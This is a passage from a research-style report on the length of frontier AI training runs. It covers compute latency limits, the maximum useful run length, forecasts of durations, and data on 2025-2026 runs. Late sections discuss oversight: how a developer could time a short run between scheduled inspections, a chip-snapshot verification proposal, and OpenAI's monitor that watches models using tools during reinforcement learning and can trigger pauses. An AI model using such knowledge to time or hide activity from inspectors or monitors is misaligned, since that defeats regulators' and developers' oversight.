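| V100 GPUs | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 GPUs | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 GPUs | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| H100s, a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| H100s, Nvidia's fastest links across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| H100s, both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
| H100s, revised batch sizes | about 3 × 10³⁰ |
| H100s, batch sizes following a DeepSeek formula | 3 × 10³³ |

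The H100 has a slightly lower limit than the older A100 because its arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and network.

The revision raises the main estimate 150-fold. It uses a formula for the critical batch size that Zhang and colleagues published a few days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper. For the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1, the formula gives batches of about 28 million tokens, while Meta used at most 16 million. Epoch AI kept 2 × 10²⁸ as its business-as-usual estimate and called for more research on batch sizes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the even higher figure based on DeepSeek's formula rather optimistic.

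The simulations leave out hardware failures, so real clusters would perform somewhat worse. They also assume 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Llama 3.1 was trained on nearly 40. For the same compute, more tokens per parameter mean a smaller model and more steps, and both make the work harder to divide.

Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts the latency limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 1 × 10³² FLOP. That estimate isn't directly comparable, because it allows nine months for the run and starts from batches of 60 million tokens. In the same analysis, power and chip supply would limit runs to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, well below the latency limit.

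Chip supply is also the nearer limit for three-month runs. The largest run on Epoch's list, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortieth of the 2 × 10²⁸ estimate. At the speed per chip achieved in training Llama 3.1, a three-month run of that estimated size would need about 6.3 million H100s, eight times the capacity of the largest data center in May 2026.

These limits rise more than proportionally with training time. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's equations, the largest efficient run grows with the square of its duration if the hardware, batch size and number of layers stay the same. Doubling the time to six months therefore quadruples the limit, to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The chips run for twice as long, and the run can use twice as many of them because a longer run can train a larger model, with larger matrices that can be split efficiently across more GPUs.

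## The argument that runs have a maximum useful length

A very long training run can produce a worse model than one that starts later and finishes on the same day, because the later run can use better chips and algorithms. Sevilla and colleagues made this argument in 2022 and concluded that large runs would probably last less than 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI's 2025 update put the limit at about nine months. Training runs for frontier language models would reach that length around 2027 if their duration kept growing 1.4x per year.

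### The basic trade-off

A developer with a fixed budget and deadline can buy chips now and train until the deadline, or wait, buy better chips and train for less time. Sevilla and colleagues looked for the starting date that gives the most compute per dollar.

They assumed that price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, improves at a constant rate *g*. For a run that starts at time *S* and ends at the deadline *T*,

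compute per dollar = *H*₀ × e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

where *H*₀ is the price-performance at time zero. A later start makes the exponential larger and the remaining time shorter. The best starting date is where the derivative with respect to *S* is zero:

*g* × (*T* − *S*) − 1 = 0, so *T* − *S* = 1 ÷ *g*

The best duration is therefore 1 ÷ *g*, whatever the budget or deadline. The rate *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 1.32x per year. At that rate, *g* is 0.281 and the best duration is 3.6 years.

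At that rate, chips improve by about 2.3% per month. In a 43-month run, one month is also about 2.3% of the training time, so the gain from waiting a month equals the loss. A developer planning a longer run would do better to wait, because a month is a smaller share of the total, while one planning a shorter run would do better to start earlier.

Gottbrath, Bailin and other astronomers at the University of Arizona had reached the same formula in 1999, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They asked a slightly different question, which was when to start a calculation of a fixed size to finish it soonest. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, any calculation that would take less than 18 ÷ ln 2 = 26 months should start at once. Longer ones can finish sooner if researchers wait. For example, a 41-month calculation finishes about three months sooner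 if they wait a year and then buy a faster computer.

### Better algorithms and bigger budgets

Few developers would plan a run of 3.6 years, and chips are not the only thing that improves. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less compute. Sevilla and colleagues used a measurement from image classifiers, a 44-fold improvement in seven years. That is 1.7x per year, or a rate of 0.541. If the developer has to choose the algorithm at the start, the two rates add up:

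1 ÷ (0.281 + 0.541) = 1.2 years

This is the source of the 14-to-15-month limit.

Budgets also grow, so a developer that waits may have more money to spend. Epoch AI had found that the compute used in large runs doubled every 6.3 months, a rate of about 1.31. Sevilla and colleagues subtracted the improvement in chips and attributed the remaining 1.03 to spending, which grew about 2.8x per year. Accounting for both chips and budgets gives a limit of 9.1 months, and adding algorithmic progress reduces it to 6.5 months.

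The rate for budgets is somewhat too high, because part of the growth in compute came from longer runs. If durations grew 1.2x per year, as the later data for that period suggest, the limit for chips and budgets would be 10.6 months instead of 9.1.

Sevilla and colleagues originally calculated 2.5 months for all three factors because of an arithmetic error. They corrected the calculation in June 2023, but the article's summary still gives less than three months for this case, and its conclusion a range that starts at 2.5 months.

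### Adding chips during a run

The calculations with rising budgets assume that the developer buys all its chips before training starts. But a developer can pause at a checkpoint and resume on a larger cluster, as the Falcon team planned to do. Sevilla and colleagues therefore also considered a developer that spends its whole budget at the start and then buys more chips as new money comes in.

If algorithms stay the same, growing budgets no longer give a reason to wait, because money that arrives next year will buy next year's chips whether or not the run has begun. The limit therefore goes back to 3.6 years.

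Algorithms change this result, as an analysis added in May 2026 shows. Sebastian DeLorenzo developed it for the article. The developer chooses an algorithm at the start, and every chip it adds later has to run that algorithm. An early start therefore makes the later chips less useful as well, and when budgets grow quickly, those chips supply much of the computing power. With rates *h* for chips, *a* for algorithms and *b* for budgets, the best duration *L* satisfies

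(1 + *a* ÷ (*h* + *b*)) × *hL* + (*ab* ÷ (*h* + *b*)²) × (e^((*h* + *b*)*L*) − 1) = 1

This equation has no algebraic solution, but a computer can solve it numerically. With the 2022 rates, *L* is 10.2 months.

| What improves while the developer waits | Can it add chips during the run? | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
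| Chips, algorithms and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | No | 6.5 months |

The article's summary still gives a limit of 14 to 15 months, but the table, with the new case added, now gives 10.2 months. Sevilla and colleagues reached the longer limit by including improvements in algorithms but not rising budgets, which they reasoned a developer able to add chips could ignore.

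### The 2025 update and the crossing date

In July 2025, Emberson and Edelman recalculated the limit with newer rates. Epoch AI by then estimated that algorithms improved 3x per year and hardware price-performance 1.35x. The natural logarithms of these factors are 1.099 and 0.300, so the limit is

1 ÷ (1.099 + 0.300) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

Nearly all of the drop from 14.6 months comes from the faster estimate for algorithms, since the rate for chips hardly changed.

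The 90% confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Emberson and Edelman estimate algorithmic progress at between 2x and 6x per year, and that range alone would move the limit from 12.1 months to 5.7. Their range for hardware, 1.25x to 1.47x, would move it only from 9.1 months to 8.1. The lowest value of each range gives 13.1 months, slightly below the interval's upper end of 14.2, so they probably used unrounded or somewhat wider estimates.

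They left out growing budgets because they believed developers could add new chips during a run. But the equation from May 2026 shows that budgets still matter in that case. With the 2025 rates, and with budgets growing 2.8x per year, it gives a maximum useful length of about 6.6 months instead of 8.6.

Emberson and Edelman estimated when runs would reach the limit by repeatedly sampling a duration trend and a limit from their estimates and calculating when the two met. The median date was May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The interval began only a month after they published, so they thought it possible, though unlikely, that the largest runs were already near their maximum useful length.

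The date also depends on where the trend line starts. Growth of 1.4x per year reaches 8.6 months in May 2027 only if the trend was at about 120 days in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. That matches EPRI's estimate for Grok 3 but not the 90 days in Epoch AI's table. Starting from 90 days, the same growth would reach the limit in about April 2028. Starting from 120 days, it would reach a lower limit of 6.6 months around August 2026.

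### A test against 95 past runs

The 2023 student project described earlier, *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, tested whether developers choose run lengths the way the argument assumes. It used a newer estimate of algorithmic progress than the 2022 article did.

| What improves while the developer waits | Limit tested in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Chips | 42.6 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 9.96 months |
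| Chips and budgets | 9.12 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 5.4 months |

The longest run in the data, OpenAI Five, took six months excluding interruptions, which exceeded only the 5.4-month limit. Including interruptions, it took 9.7 months, which also exceeds the 9.12-month limit and comes close to the 9.96-month one. However, OpenAI kept changing the system during training, whereas the limits that account for algorithmic progress assume a developer cannot change its algorithms after a run starts.

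The rest of the test looked for signs that developers were making the trade-off at all:

- **Age of the chips.** A developer that times its run to get the best hardware should use recent chips. The average run used a GPU that was 2.54 years old, which roughly halved the computing speed per dollar. For runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, the average age was three years.
- **Length and hardware quality.** Among runs from the same year, the longer ones should have started earlier, on worse chips. The author found no such relationship in any year except 2016, which had only four runs.
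- **Length and compute per dollar.** If developers already chose the best length, longer runs should not have delivered much more compute per dollar. They did, and the correlation was just as strong among the longer and larger runs.

The age of the chips is the best evidence of the three. Comparing run length with hardware quality was very unlikely to reveal a relationship, because the expected effect is tiny. If two runs end on the same day and one takes a month longer, the longer run's chips should be about 2% worse. If it takes six months longer, they should be 13% worse, but hardware ordinarily differs between developers by much more than that.

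The correlation between run length and compute per dollar is partly automatic, as the author noted, because compute per dollar is speed per dollar multiplied by time. It still suggests that most runs were much shorter than the best length. This is evidence against the idea that developers aim for that length, but it is what we would expect if that length is an upper limit.

The author also emailed researchers, most of whom didn't reply or couldn't discuss the question. Members of EleutherAI's online community said they couldn't plan around progress in chips and algorithms because it was too hard to predict. They also claimed that GPT-4's training run took longer because OpenAI changed hardware partway through, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

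The author was more than 95% confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths, and 85% confident that this would remain true. The longer limits still looked plausible. As an alternative, the author suggested a soft limit of about six months until 2030, based on the longest run in the data. Extending the trend in each year's longest run gave 6.6 months in 2030. But the longest past run is a weak guide to a maximum, especially when runs are getting longer.

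In a later comment on the project, an Epoch AI researcher agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expected a limit of roughly a year to hold while chips and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace. The limit can be correct even if developers don't calculate it, because the 2022 calculation includes only compute per dollar, and if they also lose something by releasing late, they should stop sooner.

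This reply answers much of the 2023 criticism, but it also reduces what the model can explain. If the disadvantages of a late release determine when training stops, the model doesn't explain why runs last three months instead of one or six.

### How much depends on the rate of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic improvement accounts for almost four-fifths of the combined rate in the 2025 calculation, so the result depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x per year, the same range that Emberson and Edelman used, but other estimates differ widely.

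In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is 10x per year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The estimate includes better data and post-training as well as algorithms in the narrow sense. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. At the low end, Ho derives 2.23x per year from the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

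The table below applies the formula for chips and algorithms to each estimate, with hardware improving 1.35x per year throughout.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Basis | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | Image classifiers, used in 2022 | 14.3 months |
| 2.23x | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 10.9 months |
| 3x | Epoch AI's 2025 update | 8.6 months |
| 10x | Ho's best guess | 4.6 months |
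| 50x | Upper end of Ho's interval | 2.8 months |
| 60x | MIRI | 2.7 months |

At 10x per year, the limit is 140 days, not far above the 89 to 104 days of the largest runs from 2023 and 2024. At 60x, the limit is 83 days. All of those runs exceeded that, so either their developers would have done better to start later, or 60x is the wrong rate to use here.

The second explanation is more likely. MIRI's figure describes what it takes to match a capability that some model already has. A company at the frontier wants to know how much waiting would improve its next model, and that gain may be much smaller than MIRI's figure implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of compute. A developer that waits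 without adding compute would therefore gain less than the yearly figures suggest.

Ho points out that that paper's evidence is also limited, because its experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and its estimate for 10²³ FLOP is an extrapolation. The choice between a four-month and an eleven-month limit therefore depends on poorly measured rates.

### Whether the algorithm has to stay the same

The calculations also assume, too strictly, that a developer can't benefit from algorithms invented after the run begins. Teams can change the data, the learning rate and some of the software partway through, and they can apply new post-training methods to a model whose pretraining started months before. OpenAI Five's surgery even changed the network itself.

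Suppose the developer can adopt part of the progress immediately, at a rate *a*₂, and that this makes all later computation more valuable. The rest of the algorithmic progress, at a rate *a*₁, is available only to new runs. The same method as before then gives

*L* = ln(1 + *a*₂ ÷ (*h* + *a*₁)) ÷ *a*₂

With algorithms improving 3x per year and chips 1.35x, the limit rises from 8.6 months to 10.9 if the developer can adopt half of the algorithmic progress (in logarithmic terms) during the run, and to 16.8 months if it can adopt all of it. The limit stays below the 3.3 years for hardware alone because computation late in the run uses better algorithms and so contributes more than early computation. Past the limit, the extra early months would add less than the developer would gain by starting later with better chips.

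These figures are based on the assumption that a system improved during training ends up as good as one trained with the final methods from the start. However, OpenAI Five stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun, which used the final methods throughout. Moving a half-trained model to new chips can also be inefficient, because its developers chose its size and shape to suit the old chips' memory and number formats.

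### Uneven hardware progress and chips with other uses

New generations of chips arrive every one or two years, so a developer that delays a run by a month usually gets the same chips. In Epoch AI's data on recent sales, the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew about 49% per year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. But growth was only 6% per year until mid-2024, then rose to about 100% per year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

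If only hardware improved, the best duration would be 17 years at the slow rate of hardware progress and 1.4 years at the fast rate. With algorithms also improving 3x per year, it is 10.4 months at the slow rate, 6.7 months at the fast rate, and eight months at the average rate of 49%. Uneven hardware progress therefore shifts the limit by only a few months, as Emberson and Edelman expected. But a developer that knows a new generation of hardware is about to arrive has a much better reason to wait than it would at the average rate.

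The calculation also charges the full price of the chips to one training run, but AI companies use the same chips for other work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes companies using chips to run experiments, generate training data and train models that they never release. A longer run delays the chips' return to this other work, and the formula ignores that delay.

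Sevilla and colleagues note that, by this logic, a developer that rents its chips should wait until just before the deadline, when prices are lowest, and then train briefly on many GPUs. This only works if the run needs a small share of the chips available for rent. The largest runs need more chips than developers can get at once, so they have to last longer. They also face the limits on dividing up the work described in the previous section.

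Unpredictable progress also favors shorter runs, according to Sevilla and colleagues, because a long run ties up money that the developer might later want to spend differently. Breakdowns and bugs add to the risk of a long run. For both reasons, 1 ÷ *g* is an upper limit rather than the most likely duration.

### A gradual limit

Run length matters surprisingly little near the optimum. In the model with chips and algorithms, a run of length *L* achieves this share of the highest possible effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithm:

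share = *gL* × e^(1 − *gL*)

The 2025 rates give these values:

| Run length | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 4 months | 80% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Extending a run from 3 to 8.6 months occupies the chips for almost three times as long but produces only 1.5 times the effective compute, because the longer run starts with older chips and algorithms. The last 2.6 months before the limit add 6%. A company with other uses for its cluster would have good reason to stop well before the limit.

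A company could also exceed the limit with little penalty. Sevilla and colleagues argue that competition enforces the limit even without a fixed deadline. Many companies start runs at different times, so the model released with the most compute in any quarter will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. But this assumes that the companies have similar budgets. According to the table, a company that trains for 18 months can match a rival's 8.6-month run if it spends about 1.4 times as much. The limit is better understood as a range of roughly six to twelve months in which extra time stops being worthwhile, rather than a single date after which a run becomes obsolete.

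### Forecasts of future durations

Epoch AI's forecasts account for both the upper limit and the pressure to release models quickly. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed runs would last between two and nine months through 2030. It thought runs longer than a year were unlikely because developers would want to adopt better training methods. However, one of its power calculations uses a duration of more than 300 days, which is above the nine-month limit.

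Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the duration of the largest training runs in three cases, all starting from 100 days. In the low case, duration stays at 100 days because companies compete to release better models often. In the median case, it initially grows by 13% per year. In the high case, it initially grows by 31% per year and levels off at about nine months.

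EPRI, working with Epoch AI, forecast that training runs would lengthen by 10% to 20% per year through 2030. The forecast was part of a prediction of power demand, which is higher when a developer does the same amount of training in less time. EPRI used the 14-to-15-month limit from 2022 to show that faster growth couldn't continue for long. At 26% per year, a 100-day run would approach that limit in six years. EPRI expected growth to slow well before then because Meta and Google reportedly felt great urgency not to fall behind OpenAI.

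The next table shows how long a 100-day run would become after five years at each rate.

| Forecast or trend | Growth per year | Duration after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low case | None | 100 days |
| EPRI, low | 10% | 161 days |
| Epoch AI, median | 13% at first | 184 days if the rate holds |
| EPRI, high | 20% | 249 days |
| Epoch AI, high case | 31% at first | Up to about 270 days |
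| Frontier language model trend | 40% | 538 days |

Even at EPRI's higher rate, a run in 2030 would be slightly shorter than the 8.6-month limit. If growth continued at 40%, the run would last almost 18 months.

The reasons for a slowdown are plausible, but the 10% and 20% rates are a judgment. EPRI describes them as reference scenarios and does not derive them from data. As evidence of competition, it lists eight prominent releases between March 2024 and February 2025, from Claude 3 to GPT-4.5. Frequent releases don't require short pretraining runs, though. DeepSeek-R1, which is on the list, came from further training of DeepSeek-V3. A company can also release improved versions of one model while it trains the next in a longer run.

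### Why run length matters for oversight

Regulators monitoring the development of powerful models have more time to notice a long training run than a short one. Suppose inspectors visit a data center every six months. If a three-month run starts at a random time, they have a 50% chance of arriving while it is under way. A run of six months or more would always coincide with a visit. A developer that knew the schedule could fit a three-month run between two visits.

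*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way around this problem. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, and developers would keep records of each training run. Inspectors could later check the snapshots from a sample of chips against these records and detect a forbidden run from the previous few months, even if it had already finished. Longer runs would still help, according to the write-up of the 2023 test, because researchers would have more time to study a model's behavior and internal workings before its training ended.

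## Training runs of 2025 and 2026: whether they are still getting longer

Training runs did not get longer between March 2023 and February 2025 among the largest models with a recorded training duration. There is much less evidence for later runs, and it is harder to interpret because companies now do more of their training after pretraining, and OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted or postponed some training in 2026 for safety reasons.

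### Six runs of about three months

Epoch AI's table of durations lists six models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The last two columns below show how long each run would have taken if durations had grown steadily from GPT-4's 95 days.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Recorded duration | At 1.2x per year | At 1.4x per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days | 95 days | 95 days |
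| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days | 108 days | 121 days |
| Mistral Large | Feb 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 days | 113 days | 131 days |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Jun 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 days | 119 days | 145 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days | 122 days | 150 days |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days | 135 days | 182 days |

If durations had grown 1.4x per year, Grok 3 would have trained for twice its recorded 90 days. A log-linear fit to the six durations gives a decline of about 5% per year. Its 90% interval is 0.87x to 1.04x per year, which excludes even the slower growth rate of 1.2x.

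Training compute grew about 17-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 3 because of the hardware. If 100,000 H100s did all of Grok 3's training, the estimates imply that xAI used four times as many chips as OpenAI used for GPT-4, that each chip did 4.4 times as much useful work per second, and that the run lasted 95% as long.

The narrow interval makes the result look more certain than it is. GPT-4's duration comes from a leak, and those of Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 3 are outside estimates. An analyst who has to guess the length of a large run will tend to choose one that seems normal, so guesses can be similar without being right. The six durations are suspiciously close together. By comparison, the table's six models published since 2023 that used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP took from 14 days (Meta's Movie Gen Video) to 180 days (Falcon-180B). Companies with very large clusters may plan their runs on similar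 schedules, but some of the similarity could come from the analysts' guesses.

Two years is also a short period in which to detect a trend. If durations normally vary by a factor of about 1.5 around the trend, the same six figures give an interval of roughly 0.6x to 1.5x per year, which includes 1.4x. The forecast by Emberson and Edelman implies a trend line that rises 1.4x per year, from 63 days when OpenAI released GPT-4 to about 120 days in February 2025. GPT-4's run would then be about 50% above the line and Grok 3's 25% below it, which is not unusual for this kind of data. The flat stretch could therefore mean only that GPT-4's run was long for its time.

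Grok 3 affects the fitted trend most because it is the latest run. If it took 120 days, as EPRI estimates, the fitted line rises by 8% per year, and the interval for annual growth widens to between 0.92x and 1.26x. With the same estimate, comparing only GPT-4 and Grok 3 gives growth of 13% per year, within EPRI's forecast of 10% to 20%.

The published growth rate for the years since 2020 is consistent with training durations staying flat after 2023. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the recorded duration rose from 15 days to 95, or 1.9x per year. From GPT-3 to Grok 3, it rose 1.46x per year on average, even though all of the increase had occurred by GPT-4. Extending this average into the future assumes that the earlier growth will return. GPT-3's uncertain chip count also affects this comparison.

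### Durations from 2025 and 2026

Grok 3 is the only model in the next table that was among the largest of its time. The durations for Salamandra and Beam come from their developers' reports, described earlier.

| Model | Published | Duration | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 90 days, or about 120 | Pretraining, in the 120-day estimate |
| Salamandra 2B | 2025 | 36 days | Pretraining, without stoppages |
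| Salamandra 7B | 2025 | 49 days | Pretraining, without stoppages |
| Salamandra 40B | Still in training in early 2025 | 215 days | Developers' forecast |
| FGN (earth science) | Jun 2025 | 3 days | Epoch AI's figure |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | Jul 2025 | 133 days | Epoch AI's figure |
| Beam | 2026 | 21.9 days | Pretraining, including 1.7 days of other work |

EXAONE 4.0's recorded duration of 133 days is longer than that of any of the six large models, but it used only about 1/130 of Grok 3's compute. At the speed per chip that Meta reached with Llama 3.1, about 590 GPUs could have done the work in that time, and 2,048 GPUs could have done it in 38 days. The long duration therefore suggests a modest cluster, as with BLOOM in 2022, and is weak evidence of how long the largest runs take.

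An outside estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese language model, suggests a much shorter run. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters, estimates that each training step takes about 16 seconds, assuming 2,048 H100s and batches of 67 million tokens. At that pace, training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 42 days. Each GPU would perform about 390 trillion operations per second, close to the speed for Llama 3.1, so the step time is realistic for a cluster of that size. But the cluster size is an assumption, and with twice as many GPUs the run would take about three weeks.

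Some recent models have been trained on about as much text as the leading open models of 2024. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 15.1 trillion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for another language model. In these two cases, which may not be typical, larger datasets were not a reason for longer runs.

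Reported durations will also be hard to compare if developers round them heavily. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, includes the time needed to build a model among its indicators. Developers need only report this time to one significant figure, in weeks, days or hours. A developer could therefore report EXAONE 4.0's 133 days as 100, which would hide the difference from Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The reported time can also include evaluation and red teaming (testing for harmful behavior). Epoch AI's definition covers only training, so the two standards can give different durations for the same model.

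### Ways to finish sooner

A developer can shorten a run by using less computation per token. Kimi K2 Thinking has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, whereas Llama 3.1-405B used all 405 billion. Kimi K2 Thinking therefore needs about one-thirteenth as much computation per token in training. This is why *Dion3* could estimate that a run would take weeks on one-eighth as many GPUs as Meta used for Llama 3.1.

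Lower-precision arithmetic makes chips faster. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The gain for a whole run is smaller, because developers keep some calculations at higher precision and the chips still exchange data. If a 90-day run spends two-thirds of its time on multiplications that can be done twice as fast, it shrinks to 60 days. DeepSeek-V3 already used 8-bit numbers for much of its training in 2024, so later models that do the same gain no speed advantage over it.

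How a developer splits text into tokens also affects the duration of a run. *Motif 3* estimates, from samples of English, Korean and mathematical text, that its 12.5 trillion tokens would have been more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared. If every token takes the same time to process, a run that takes 90 days with 15 trillion tokens would take 75 days with the same text split into 12.5 trillion.

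Larger clusters shorten training runs only if developers don't use all of the added capacity for larger models. Until early 2025, the developers of the largest models mostly used it for that. OpenAI's GPT-5 may be an exception. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was the first main GPT model that probably took less compute than the one before it. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI could therefore have finished GPT-5's final run sooner than GPT-4.5's, or it could have given the run fewer chips and used the rest for experiments.

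Competition was one reason for the smaller run. Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI argues that a larger pretraining run of several months, followed by post-training, would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. Instead, OpenAI did more post-training on a smaller model and released GPT-5 in August 2025.

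### Longer post-training

Until recently, post-training used too little compute to add much to the length of a run. Epoch AI estimates that most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. If both stages ran at the same speed, a model that took 90 days to pretrain would need less than a day of post-training.

This changed around September 2024 with the training methods behind reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match the performance of $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind. On the same cluster, a 90-day pretraining run would then take nine days. The tenfold saving is rough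 and varies with the test used to compare the models.

The time saved might not last, because developers could also increase post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months. Epoch AI expected this growth to slow within about a year, because post-training would by then be a large part of the total budget. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

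Post-training can take longer than its compute suggests. In pretraining, the text already exists and the chips can process many tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce an answer one token after another, or carry out a task with tools, before the developer can score the result and adjust the model. If a practice task takes an hour and the developer updates the model after each batch of tasks, 500 updates would take 500 hours, or about 21 days. More chips would not make any single task finish sooner.

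Developers can avoid part of this wait by updating the model while slow tasks are still running. The drawback is that the model then learns partly from the actions of its earlier versions. Larger models are also slower at such tasks. Epoch AI gives this as one reason OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5.

Safety monitoring adds to the computing a training run needs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that watches the company's stronger models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. If producing the model's actions takes three-quarters of the chips' time, and monitoring runs on the same chips, a 60-day run would take 69 days. Using separate chips for monitoring would avoid the delay but raise the cost.

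The system can also lead to a run being stopped. If it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Large runs used to stop mainly because of faulty hardware or unstable training, and this adds a cause that depends on the model's behavior.

Pretraining still matters, however. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) discusses an OpenAI chart of its base models, meaning the models as they stand after pretraining, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The chart shows that newer models are better at predicting the next token in a piece of text. But it plots the results against dates, not training compute. The improvement could have come from longer runs, larger clusters or better data, so the chart can't show whether pretraining got longer.

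### One base model, several releases

A single training duration makes sense when a company trains a model once and then releases it. It makes less sense when the company keeps a base model and gives it new post-training every few months. Suppose pretraining takes 80 days and post-training for the first release takes another 20. After a gap of 120 days, the company returns to the base model and spends 30 days on post-training for a second release. There are at least three defensible durations for that second release:

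| Method of counting | Duration |
|---|---|
| New post-training only | 30 days |
| Pretraining plus new post-training | 110 days |
| Calendar time from the first pretraining step | 250 days |

Under Epoch AI's current rules, the duration depends on whether the company released the base model before the second round of post-training began. If it did, the 80 days don't count and the duration is 30 days. If it kept the base model private, the duration is 110 days, even though the training work is identical. DeepSeek-R1 is a real example of the first case. DeepSeek had already published DeepSeek-V3, so the rules would leave V3's 57 days out of R1's duration.

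Reusing models could also distort a trend. If companies reuse more of their published models, recorded durations could fall even though each pretraining run takes as long as before. If they reuse unpublished models, the table can list the same 80 days of training several times under different model names.

The end of pretraining is also becoming less distinct. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training so that the model settles, which requires them to decide in advance when the run will end. *K2-Horizon* reports that all but the smallest of its models finished pretraining with the learning rate still at its peak. The team averaged the last few checkpoints to get a similar effect. A team that works this way doesn't need to fix the length of the run at the start. It can stop, test the averaged model and continue from the latest checkpoint if it wants more training.

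After the first phase of pretraining, the team training K2-Horizon's 375-billion-parameter model updated the data mixture and raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps to keep the model stable. It then began a further stage that it calls mid-training. Counting only the first phase, or only pretraining, would give a shorter duration than counting everything up to the finished model.

Training on another model's output raises a similar question. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute for a larger model that generated some of its data, and the same question applies to training time. If a company trains a large model for 90 days and uses it to generate data for a smaller model that trains for 20 days, the smaller model's training duration is 20 days under the usual definition, even though it depended on the 90-day run.

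### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in 2026. The lost time counts toward a model's training duration only if the run had already begun and the duration includes stoppages. Epoch AI's rules don't specify whether to include stoppages.

| Event | Calendar time from first step to last | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Counts for runs already under way | Doesn't count |
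| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run | Counts only if pretraining is part of the same run | Doesn't count |
| OpenAI's September pause | Counts if OpenAI resumed the same run | Doesn't count |
| Anthropic's pause in some training environments | Counts | Counts if training continued in others |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

OpenAI's first pause followed a July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and test its research systems and to extend its monitoring. A two-week pause would lengthen a 90-day run to 104 days, as long as the longest of the six large runs. An analyst who knew only the start and end dates could mistake the pause for a longer training schedule.

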